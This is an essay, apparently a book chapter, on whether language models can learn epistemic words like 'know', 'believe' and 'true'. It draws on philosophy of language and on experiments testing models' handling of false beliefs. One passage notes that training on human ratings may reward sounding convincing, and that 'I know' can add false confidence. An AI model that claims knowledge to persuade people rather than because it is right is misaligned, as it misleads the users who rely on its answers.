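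"True" may vary in a similar way. Suppose the girl puts her rabbit under the bed, and her brother moves it while she is out of the room. When her father asks where it is, she says, "Under the bed." If "true" means fitting the facts, her answer isn't true. If it can also mean fitting the speaker's evidence, someone could reasonably call it true.

In experiments published in 2022, Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun found that adults' use of "true" varied substantially, even for ordinary factual claims. They concluded that the word is ambiguous between correspondence to the facts and coherence. This is awkward for Horwich's account, on which people's use of "true" rests on the equivalence schema. Someone who says that the girl's answer was true, but denies that the rabbit was under the bed, has rejected an instance of the schema that doesn't involve a liar sentence.

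Another explanation is that such people are defending her honesty. "Is her answer true?" can sound like an accusation, and "telling the truth" often means not lying. An experimenter could check this by letting participants say that the girl was honest before asking whether what she said was true. If some still said yes, that would be much better evidence of a second meaning. If there is one, a child has to learn both meanings and work out from the situation which one a speaker intends, and the schema explains only one of them.

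### Errors of performance

If people's verdicts change with the number of screens, their use of words may seem a poor basis for explaining what the words mean. The order of the stories also affects their verdicts. People are more willing to say that the character in a Gettier case knows if they have just read about a justified belief that was false.

Turri replies that people who ascribe knowledge in his cases are not assessing them competently. Linguists say something similar about "The horse raced past the barn fell". Many English speakers reject this sentence at first, then accept it when they see that it means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell". Their first reaction was an error of *performance*, a slip in applying what they had learned, and doesn't show that their grammar forbids the sentence. Someone who lost track of which burglar left the pen may likewise misapply "know"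 without misunderstanding it. In Turri's Indian sample, 43 per cent of those who failed a comprehension question ascribed knowledge, compared with 15 per cent of those who passed them all.

But the reply needs a way to recognise errors without assuming that the philosophers are right. Turri says that if ordinary people kept ascribing knowledge in very closely matched Gettier cases, while all the professionals denied it and no theory could justify treating those cases differently, he would conclude that ordinary people can't assess such cases competently. On this policy, it is hard to see how anything ordinary speakers said could count against the professionals. Those who explain meaning by dispositions had the same problem in defining "normal" conditions.

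A fairer test is whether speakers correct themselves. People who reread the sentence about the horse usually accept it and keep accepting it. If people who had said that Katie knows changed their answer after seeing the story in stages, and kept the new answer when they reread the original, their first answer would look like a slip. If their answer changed with each new presentation, it would be more reasonable to say that their mastery of "know" doesn't settle whether Katie knows. Turri gave different versions to different people, so his results can't distinguish these possibilities.

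The instability also affects some conditions of use more than others. In the study by Machery and colleagues, every national group denied knowledge more often for the false belief than for the Gettier cases on the second question, by 2.7 to 32.4 percentage points. Speakers can therefore rely on their use of "know" when they say that knowledge requires truth, but less so when they say which kinds of luck exclude it. Someone who thinks Katie knows that there is a pen on her table may have mastered the word as well as someone who disagrees.

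## Whether text can take the place of observed situations

The people who disagree about Katie's pen all learned "know" from others who used the word around them. The fourth step of the argument is that a language model encounters the same kind of uses in text. But a model that reads about the lost rabbit can't look under the bed to check whether the rabbit is there.

### What a child and a model each receive

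The table compares the girl with a model in the first stage of its training, when it only predicts text.

| | The girl | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | She sees the bed, the basket and her father's face | It gets whatever a writer chose to describe |
| Sentences | She hears everyday talk, much of it about what is going on around her | It gets trillions of tokens about almost everything |
| Shared attention | She and her father look for the same rabbit, and each can tell where the other is looking | It gets text that people wrote for one another |
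| Correction | Her father tells her when she is wrong | It incurs a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability |
| A stake in being right | She wants her rabbit | It has nothing to gain or lose except the penalty |

The model gets far more sentences than a child does, and the experiments with silent clips suggested that sentences matter most for learning "know". Not seeing the scenes therefore hurts the model less in learning "know" than in learning "rabbit".

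Shared attention is harder to do without, at least for children. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) cites evidence that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new name from someone attending to the same thing they were, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen. Other learners may not need what these children needed, since a toddler can ignore the television, whereas training adjusts a model on all the text it receives.

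Children and language models also get different kinds of correction. Suppose a web page says, "Everyone knows that we use only ten per cent of our brains." Training penalises a model for failing to predict this sentence, whether or not it is true. But the girl's father took back "you know where it is" because the rabbit wasn't there. Text does contain many examples of people correcting one another, so the model is like a child who overhears many corrections but never receives one about her own use of a word.

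### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no amount of text could take the place of observed situations. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

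The octopus manages small talk. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A accepts this reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because he doesn't know what the words "bear" and "stick" stand for.

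The argument behind the story runs:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, in particular to what speakers use it to communicate.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text receives expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information for a learner to work out how they relate to anything else.
4. So such a system can't learn what expressions mean.

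Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out eventually, because people always have new things to say and he would have to memorise infinitely many replies. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Their expectation has not held up well. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult, and they therefore retold the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch.

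That leaves the claim that even the octopus's good replies mean nothing to him. Better performance can't refute this claim, because the dispute is over whether good performance shows understanding. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), roughly half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

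The octopus has difficulty with "coconut" because he couldn't pick one out from a pile of objects. He seems to have no such disadvantage with "know", since nobody can pick knowing out from a pile of objects, but how well he understands the word still depends on how well he understands the claims that people say they know. Suppose B writes, "I know where there's fresh water," and the next day, "I only thought I knew. It was salty." The octopus could learn from such messages that people withdraw "know" when a claim turns out to be false. But he has no idea what water is, so he would learn this only as a pattern in how "know" occurs with other words.

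### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They point out that "justice" and "wit" have no obvious object to refer to, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like. A country could have stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only online. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it, and anyone who understands these connections can recognise a kind of stamp they have never seen.

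Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a word is mostly its *conceptual role*, which is how the concept behind it connects with other concepts. Text contains evidence about these roles because people used their concepts when they wrote it. They compare learning the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which gravity causes. They accept that words can refer to things, but treat reference as an optional part of a word's role.

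Epistemic terms suit this account well. People ask "How do you know?" and "Why do you think so?", but not "Why do you know?" They come to know something when they find it out and no longer know it when they forget it. The equivalence schema for "true" connects one sentence with another, so a learner who has only sentences can still follow it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of connected words, so something must tie a learner's network to the actual world. Without that tie, a learner might follow the schema for "true" perfectly and still connect neither "rabbit" nor "basket" with anything. It could call a claim true whenever it was ready to make the claim, but have no idea what would make the claim true.

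Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a network learned from text may match the world's structure closely enough to fit only one part of the world. They cite evidence that models trained on text arrange colour words much as colours are arranged in perception. Large models could also place other colour words after seeing a few examples of words paired with colours. This is encouraging for "red", but nobody has a chart of knowledge and ignorance to compare with a model's arrangement of "know", "think" and "guess".

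Correct sentences don't show that a model gives a word the right role. Piantadosi and Hill say that showing this requires examining how the model's internal states relate to one another. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the problem with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If all the cats have pointed ears and slit pupils, the network's answers fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. In the same way, a model's ordinary uses of "know" may fit both a rule that what is known must be true and a rule that it must be generally accepted.

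Budding argues that language models can have *tacit knowledge* of a rule, meaning an internal structure that causes behaviour fitting the rule without stating the rule. In one experiment she describes, researchers altered a model's internal association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that the model placed the tower in Berlin. The model then also said that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. In a comparable experiment on "know", researchers would find and alter whatever makes a model stop saying that people "know" something when they turn out to be wrong, and then check which of the model's other uses of the word changed.

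### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a speaker needs experience of what a word refers to. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to someone. He has said something false about Peano, even though all he knows about the mathematician comes from reading one sentence that wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof.

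Luke, unlike the ants, picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. If the model belongs to the community that uses those words, its "Peano" also refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong. Membership may require some implicit intention to use words as others do, and they don't settle whether models have one. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer another account, in which models are outside the community but their words still refer because the models respond to whether their training data is intelligible.

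Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with the imagined case of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. Eventually he writes messages like "Get me out of here!" They expect most people would say that his words refer to things outside the chamber. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that reference requires sight or touch. But Izzy also converses with people and wants to get out, so his case is weaker evidence about a learner that only predicts what others have written.

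This defence of reference explains how a model's words could be meaningful, but it doesn't show that the model has mastered them, so it can't support the argument's conclusion about "know". Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen point out that someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches when he says "beech". If he points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is making a mistake about beeches. Similarly, a model that said the girl "knew" the rabbit was under the bed would make a false claim about knowledge. The word would have its ordinary conditions of use even though the model had not learned them.

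Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that reference requires more than a historical chain. We can't inspect other speakers' thoughts, Rhee says, so we judge what they refer to by whether they distinguish cases, accept corrections, explain connections and keep to the topic. This test suits epistemic terms better than a historical chain does, because someone who never accepted corrections could hardly have learned to withdraw a claim to "know" something. Rhee thinks models may have a derivative kind of reference, which training extracts from how people write about the world, but denies that they acquire it through understanding.

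### Internal states that can be wrong

Coelho Mollo and Millière look inside the model for a connection to the world. They start from theories of how a brain state can be *about* something. These theories usually require that the state carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and that evolution or learning gave the state the function of carrying that information. Smoke has no such function, so it can't be mistaken. Some nerve cells in the visual system evolved to respond to edges, so a response when there is no edge is a mistake.

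A model could meet the first condition through its training text, because people who have been to Paris write differently about Paris than about Rome. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which researchers predicted cities' coordinates from language models' internal states more accurately than chance. Training might meet the second condition by preserving states that carry useful information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models adjusted using human ratings are especially likely to meet the conditions.

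Whether ratings help depends on what the raters reward. If they check facts, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, training favours internal states of the model that carry information about Australia. But raters may instead prefer whatever sounds convincing, and training then favours states that carry information about what convinces them. This is a particular danger with "I know", which makes an answer sound more convincing whether or not it is right.

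Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not crediting models with any conception of truth or falsity. An edge-detecting cell can be wrong without having a concept of error. Their account could explain how a model's word "rabbit" comes to be about rabbits, a connection the octopus lacked. To understand "true", a learner must also treat claims, including its own, as possibly wrong.

### Whether epistemic terms favour a reader

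Text has some advantages over observed situations for learning how people use "know" and "think". A novelist may tell the reader that a letter is in the desk and then that Anna thinks her husband burned it. Someone watching Anna would see only a woman sitting at a desk. Trials, newspaper corrections, scientific disputes and family quarrels produce sentences about who knew something and who only thought they did. Parents in the Boston recordings rarely talked about people outside the conversation or used "think" in the past tense, whereas novels often do both.

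Text probably also contains far more retractions than a small child hears, and retractions are what distinguish truth from mere acceptance. Many pages report the same retraction, but a model should still have plenty of independent cases.

However, a learner who has only text cannot check the uses of "true" and "know" it reports against the situations themselves. If a biography says that a general knew the bridge was down, a model can compare this with other texts but not with the bridge. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) contrasts the model with a child, who begins by trusting her own senses and the people who look after her, and later learns when to doubt them. A model's training data, he says, seem to be "all of a kind". He adds that developers could train a model on random grammatical sentences and get a system with the same structure and function, so the accuracy of the text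 is irrelevant to the system.

Stokhof is right that the penalty for a bad prediction doesn't depend on whether the text is true. But text can still teach a model how "know" relates to what happens next. In stories, characters who "know" where the key is usually find it, and those who only "thought" they knew often don't. A model trained on random sentences would not learn this, because those sentences lack the pattern.

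Children can't check most of what they hear either. The girl takes it on trust that milk comes from cows. But she can sometimes find out that a claim is false before anyone says so, as she did when she looked under the bed. The model can only read that the space under the bed is empty. It might then take "true" to mean "what the narrator says", a rule that gives the right answers in most novels.

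Other sentences would count against the rule, because some narrators lie, historians correct earlier historians, and people write things like "We may all be wrong about this." A learner can discover from such sentences, without looking under beds, that being true differs from being written down. Looking adds an example of the difference that doesn't consist of words. The cases of the octopus and Izzy push us toward opposite judgements about whether a learner could understand the difference without ever having such an example.

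### Reproducing a use and taking part in it

Wittgenstein's followers disagree about this partly because he tied meaning to use, and "use" can include more or less of what people do. In the *Investigations* he imagined that everyone has a box with something in it called a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The word could have an ordinary use even if the boxes contained different things, or nothing. Some readers conclude that understanding is a public skill rather than a hidden state. On this view, a model that uses "know" correctly, answers questions about it and accepts corrections passes the only test we apply to one another, and anything hidden inside the model is as irrelevant as what is in the boxes.

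Other readers reply that producing the right words is only part of the use. Bender and Koller say that "use" in the slogan "meaning is use" refers to how people communicate in the real world, not to how words are distributed in a body of text. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, calls the words around a word its *co-text*, and reserves *context* for everything that bears on its meaning, including the situation, the speaker's purpose and the life that speakers share. On this view, a model has only co-text. People can learn the word "shehnai" by reading that it is a kind of Indian oboe, but they already know what music is.

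Durt also thinks that co-text, the text surrounding a word, can make up for a surprising amount of missing context, because the patterns in what people write come from what they do. This makes it harder to say what the model lacks. If co-text made up for everything that showed in a conversation, any remaining difference between the model and a human speaker would either lie outside conversation or be like the beetle in Wittgenstein's box, something private that plays no part in how words are used.

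Stokhof places the difference between people and machines outside conversation. He agrees that understanding is an ability and that we shouldn't look for a special mental state behind it, a view that treats people and machines more equally. But he argues that having the same ability doesn't make something a participant in the same practice. We can compare the Mississippi's speed with a runner's, but the river doesn't compete in races. To take part in a human practice, a machine would also have to act with some independence, and the point of the practice would have to be close to human concerns. Stokhof says that understanding comes in degrees and that we judge it by different standards for a school pupil and a mathematician. He doesn't conclude that models understand nothing.

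For "know", the two readings differ over what happens after someone uses the word. When the father says "Mummy knows where it is", the girl stops searching and goes to ask her mother. A model that has only learned to continue text can do no more than write that the girl went to ask. If understanding "know" includes being guided by it in this way, such a model has only part of the word's use. This explains what is missing better than the claim that the model has no inner experience, because someone could build a machine that did go and ask.

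### Answering for "I know"

The practice matters most when speakers talk about themselves. As Austin pointed out, a person who says "I know" gives others her word. If the father says "I know it's in the car" and it isn't, the family has to turn back, and next time his wife will tell him to check. A chatbot that says "I know" can mislead someone just as badly, but the consequences fall on the person who relied on it. A complaint may change what the chatbot writes later in the conversation, but it doesn't normally change the model itself.

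Even if a language model can't be held responsible for its claims, it could still understand "know" and "true", including that speakers are held responsible for what they claim to know. In the same way, a twelve-year-old may be too young to sign a binding contract but old enough to explain what a contract is. An opponent can reply that the twelve-year-old has at least made and broken promises to her friends, while the model has only been trained on text about people who did.

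Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, which also applies here. Adults don't hold a three-year-old responsible for much when she says "I know!", but she does mind when the rabbit isn't there, and adults gradually expect more of her. A model trained only on text could therefore come closer to understanding "she knows", which describes someone else, than to meaning "I know" as adults mean it.

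### Images, tools and checked answers

Many current models no longer learn from text alone. This matters to the dispute because Bender and Koller's argument was only about systems that learn by predicting text. They allowed that a system could learn some meaning if its data connected words with something else. A large collection of photographs would not be enough without captions or something else to show which words go with which pictures.

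Pictures should help a model learn "rabbit" and "basket", and so what it is for the rabbit to be in the basket. They should help less directly with "know", which nobody could identify from silent film. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a model with the world. They imagine brain implants that record everything people see, hear and do from birth, and a model trained on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. Like a text model, it would still have only data that people produced by dealing with the world, though the data would be much richer.

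Such a model would get nearly everything in the girl's column of the table, including the empty space under the bed and her father's tone of voice. But it would always be following someone else's search, so it could not choose to look in the basket first and find out whether that was a good idea.

Tools bring a language model closer to acting and seeing what happens, because when it runs a computer program or searches a database, it receives a result that depends on what it did. Durt holds that even sensors and motors would give a language model only more co-text, data that relate to other data. But a similar objection would apply to children, whose brains receive only nerve signals. Durt answers that a child already finds the world meaningful before she learns any words. That may be so, but it concerns what the child brings to her experience, and it leaves open whether a learner could come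 to understand something by acting and observing the results.

Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. They argued that the model could not learn what the code meant if it never saw what the programs did. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to recognise and interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning. A developer who runs a model's code and rewards the model for passing tests provides this kind of information directly. Code can fail these tests even if it looks right to a human rater.

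This gives training a difference between seeming right and being right, but it doesn't yet connect that difference with the word "know". A developer could connect them by rewarding the word itself. Suppose a model gets 1 point if it says "I know" and gives the right answer, loses 3 points if it says "I know" and is wrong, and gets 0 if it says "I don't know". If its probability of being right is p, saying "I know" earns on average:

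p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

This is more than 0 only if p is greater than 0.75. A model trained in this way is rewarded according to whether it is right, so it should learn to say "I know" when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. But this rule covers only when to claim knowledge. A model could follow it perfectly and still count someone who was 90 per cent likely to be right, but turned out to be wrong, as having known. To teach it otherwise, the developer would also have to reward it for responding to a claim that had failed the check by saying, as the girl's father did, "You thought you knew."

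## How language models use "know", "believe" and "true"

A reward like this would shape what a model says about its own knowledge. Researchers have more often tested how models handle what other people say they know or believe. Most of these models were trained further after learning to predict text, so a mistake could come from either stage.

### Users who believe something false

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reported tests of 15 language models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a larger version, with 24 models, in November 2025. The researchers began with 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half were true according to sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the researchers made the other half false by changing a detail. They put each sentence into 13 kinds of question, for a total of 13,000 questions.

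In one kind of question, the user says "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks whether he believes it. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes because the user has just said so. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the sentence was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the score fell from over 90 per cent for true sentences to 14.4 per cent for false ones, according to Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025).

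James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 per cent". Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to.

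The models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives separate averages for newer models (GPT-4o and later) and older ones.

| How much less often models acknowledged false beliefs than true ones | "I believe that..." | "Mary believes that..." |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 38.6% | 15.5% |
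| Newer models | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had trouble with false beliefs introduced by "I believe", but not with Mary's false beliefs. If they had taken "believe" to apply only to true beliefs, they would have failed with Mary as well. So they had learned that people can believe false things, which many three-year-olds seem to miss about "think".

People often use "I believe" differently from "Mary believes". A father who says "I think it's pretty warm now" is mainly talking about the weather, and someone who disagrees will say that it's cold. Likewise, most people who hear "I believe we use only 10 per cent of our brains" would reply to the claim about brains. The models did this even when the user had asked about his belief. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré called this a confusion between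 attributing a belief and verifying a fact. He wants a system to register what the speaker thinks and then check the fact.

Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. When the question became "Do I *really* believe that?", the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent. Dolan takes this as a sign that the models may be matching superficial patterns. But "really" changes the question to whether the speaker is sincere. Nobody can tell that from a single remark, so "undeterminable" would be a reasonable answer.

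### Eighteen ways to state a belief

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the cause by asking the same question with 18 expressions, such as "I suppose that", "I was told that" and "I seriously doubt that". They tested ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on the 1,000 sentences from the earlier study. The models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their internal numbers.

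With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the sentence was true than when it was false. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". But with "seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when the sentence was false.

According to Nguyen and Salim, when the models are asked whether the user believes something, they instead check whether it is true. This explains the reversal, because a model that checks the facts will accept that the user doubts a false sentence, but may not accept that the user doubts a true one.

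To test the explanation, the researchers had another model sort samples of the written reasoning by main strategy. In about 43 per cent of the samples, the main strategy was checking the fact. When the sentence was false, these samples led to the right answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. The difference could have come from which questions prompted checking, so the researchers also added instructions that required or forbade it.

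| Accuracy on false sentences | No instruction | Must check the fact | Must not check the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One sentence of instruction therefore removed much of the problem. The researchers also intervened inside the models to reduce the weight each gave to the words of the false claim while producing its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent, while accuracy at judging the same sentences false fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

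Fact-checking is a good explanation for "believe", but the low scores for "vaguely remember" may also arise because "remember" is usually factive, like "know". If the girl says she remembers leaving her rabbit under the bed and it was never there, her father can say, "You can't remember that, because it didn't happen." A model that answers "no" when the user claims to remember something false may be applying the verb correctly, although the test counts this as a mistake.

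More generally, a model could also pass the test without understanding the verb in the question. Suppose someone says, "I gorp that the rabbit is under the bed. Do I gorp that the rabbit is under the bed?" You can answer "yes" without knowing what "gorp" means. Since "yes" was always the right answer, the instruction not to check facts may have helped by encouraging the models to repeat what the user had said. Similarly, the high scores for Mary's beliefs rule out the mistake of thinking that people believe only what is true, but they show little understanding beyond that.

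So both the poor scores on users' false beliefs and the good scores are weak evidence about whether models understand "believe". Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, and they warn that an instruction that works for one question may stop working during a long conversation.

### Claims to know something false

Repetition is less useful for "know". If a user claims to know something false, a competent speaker will deny that the user knows it. According to Dolan, the models in Suzgun's study rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood. They usually checked the sentence or rejected it without mentioning the word "know".

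This isn't necessarily a failure. If the girl says "I know it's under the bed" and her father answers "It isn't", his answer is enough for her to conclude that she didn't know. People seldom also comment on the word "know".

The models' reasoning about longer sentences is more informative. Some questions concerned what James knows about what Mary knows. If James knows that Mary knows that it is raining, then it is raining, because each "knows" requires what follows it to be true. Nearly all the adults in Khemlani's experiment drew the conclusion from a sentence of this form. Gemini 2 Flash handled these questions well, but other models struggled. Even models that reached the right answer sometimes reasoned that knowledge implies truth and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. Someone who had learned that only truths can be known would have no reason to rely on this in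 only some cases.

The models may have had the rule available but applied it only when the wording prompted them to. Fact-checking could also interfere, since a model that can already tell whether the sentence is true doesn't need to infer it from what James knows. A cleaner test would use statements the model can't check, such as one about what is in Mary's pocket, so that it could reach the answer only through the word "know".

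### What "thinks" suggests and what a character saw

A more demanding kind of test requires the model to work out what someone thinks from what that person has seen. Psychologists developed such tasks for children, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a 2024 report by Michal Kosinski that GPT models solve the standard ones about as often as young children do. But those tasks are well known, so the answers may have been in the models' training text.

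Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used passages written for an earlier study to reduce this risk. In a typical passage, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either while John is watching or while he is away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions.

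The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word. If it gives "box" 0.4 and "basket" 0.2, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.69. A positive difference means the model favours the original place. If the model has understood the story, the difference should be positive when John was away and negative when he watched.

The study compared 41 open-weight models from five families with 613 people, who each completed one passage. Some of the models had only learned to predict text, so their results are a fairly direct test of what a learner can pick up that way. In 14 of the 41, whether John had seen the move made a reliable difference, always in the right direction. The models favoured the correct place 56.4 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50, and the best reached 74.5 per cent. People were right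 about 82.7 per cent of the time.

The choice of verb had a separate effect. Both people and models favoured the box, where the book no longer was, more after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", so "thinks" made them readier to suppose that John was mistaken. This effect was about as large in people as in the median model (49th percentile). By contrast, what John had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's.

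Trott and colleagues suggest why the two effects differ. A speaker who says "John thinks it's in the box" could have said "John knows", so choosing the weaker verb hints that John may be wrong. If writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false claims, a model can learn this association from which words occur together, as long as it can also tell which claims are doubtful. Working out what John saw is harder because the model has to track where the book is, who was in the room and when, and no particular word indicates this.

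A model with only the first ability would have learned what "thinks" suggests without learning when it applies. It would tend to treat John as mistaken because the writer used "thinks", even if John had just watched the book go into the basket. People make this mistake too, but they rely much more on what John saw.

The study is less informative about "know". Trott and colleagues describe "thinks" as non-factive, but the phrase they compared it with, "looks for", isn't factive either. Their result may be partly due to the wording "looks for", since story characters who look for a thing often go to where it really is. Putting "John knows the book is in the..." into the same passages would show whether models treat what someone knows as true.

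A test of 41 models also can't show what word statistics could teach in principle, because accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's size, and the sample left out the most advanced closed models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports newer results from a different belief-tracking test, in which a model gets credit only if it answers every version of a question correctly. In 2023 the best score was 12.3, by GPT-4. GPT-5.5 has since reached 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, while people scored 87.5. Part of the remaining gap comes from inconsistency, because the models got some versions of a question right and others wrong, even though every version required the same reasoning. People did about equally well on all versions.

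These newer models have had a lot of training beyond text prediction, so we can't tell how much of their progress came from reading. But their progress suggests that the limits of the 41 models may not be permanent.

### Judging what a player believes

People also decide what someone believes by watching what she does. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched animations of a player searching a maze for coloured keys, some hidden in boxes. One group wrote sentences about what the player believed, such as "The player did not know if box 2 contained a red key." Other groups rated how likely such sentences were to be true as the animation went on.

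In one animation, the player first walked away from box 3, and people thought it fairly likely that she believed the box was empty. They lowered their ratings after she opened box 2, found nothing and walked back towards box 3. She might have thought all along that a key could be in box 3 but that it was more likely to be in box 2.

The researchers compared people's ratings with those of two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At best, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.52 and Gemini's at 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models got these results after the researchers described the player's moves and showed them how people had rated other sentences. GPT-4o gave high ratings to many sentences that people found unlikely, and when the player did something new, its ratings often didn't change in the same direction as people's.

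A program that the researchers built themselves reached 0.76. It considers which combinations of goals and beliefs would make the player's moves sensible, gives each a probability, and then checks the sentence against them. To do this, it needs an explicit account of the words:

- The player *believes* that p if she gives p a probability of at least 0.75.
- She is *certain* that p if she gives it at least 0.95.
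- She *knows* that p if she believes that p and p is true.
- She *doesn't know* that p if p is true and she doesn't believe it.

The last line makes "know" factive even with "not", which many of Dudley's three-year-olds had not yet learned. The line before it defines knowledge as just true belief, so a player who guessed confidently and happened to be right would count as knowing. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgements about knowledge also depend on justification, which their program leaves out.

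The program had an advantage because the researchers designed it for this kind of maze and chose its thresholds to fit the human ratings. Only 37 of the 469 sentences in the full collection were about knowledge or ignorance, so the comparison is mainly about "believe". But it shows that in 2024 a language model could use these words fluently and still judge poorly whether they applied to someone it was observing.

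### Saying what you don't believe

Suppose Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, because the gate could be closed without Robin believing it, but it is absurd for her to say so. G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who state something present themselves as believing it, so Robin conveys a belief in the first half of her sentence and denies it in the second. Austin's "I know it's in the car, but I may be wrong" is odd for a similar reason.

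A learner who had mastered only what makes sentences true would miss this. In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models notice it. They used 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, together with Claude Haiku 5.5, and ran each with and without written reasoning. From each of 200 simple statements they made three remarks:

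- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They told the models that Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the first most often, Moore's kind of sentence less often, and the last least often. People rank them in the same order. Only Haiku, when it wrote out its reasoning, ranked them differently.

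The models might have learned only that sentences of this form are bad. To test this, the researchers kept the words the same but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks her to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because reading a line aloud doesn't commit her to it. In the control, Robin is in the same classroom but says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", and "It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet.

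| Rise in acceptance when Robin is reading aloud (percentage points) | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | 53 | 40 |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | 6 | 15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | 10 |

Most of the models therefore distinguished stating something from reading it aloud. This is a sophisticated skill, and many theories about "true" and "know" imply that a learner should have it.

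Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reached their verdicts. A listener who reasons about the speaker can use this rule:

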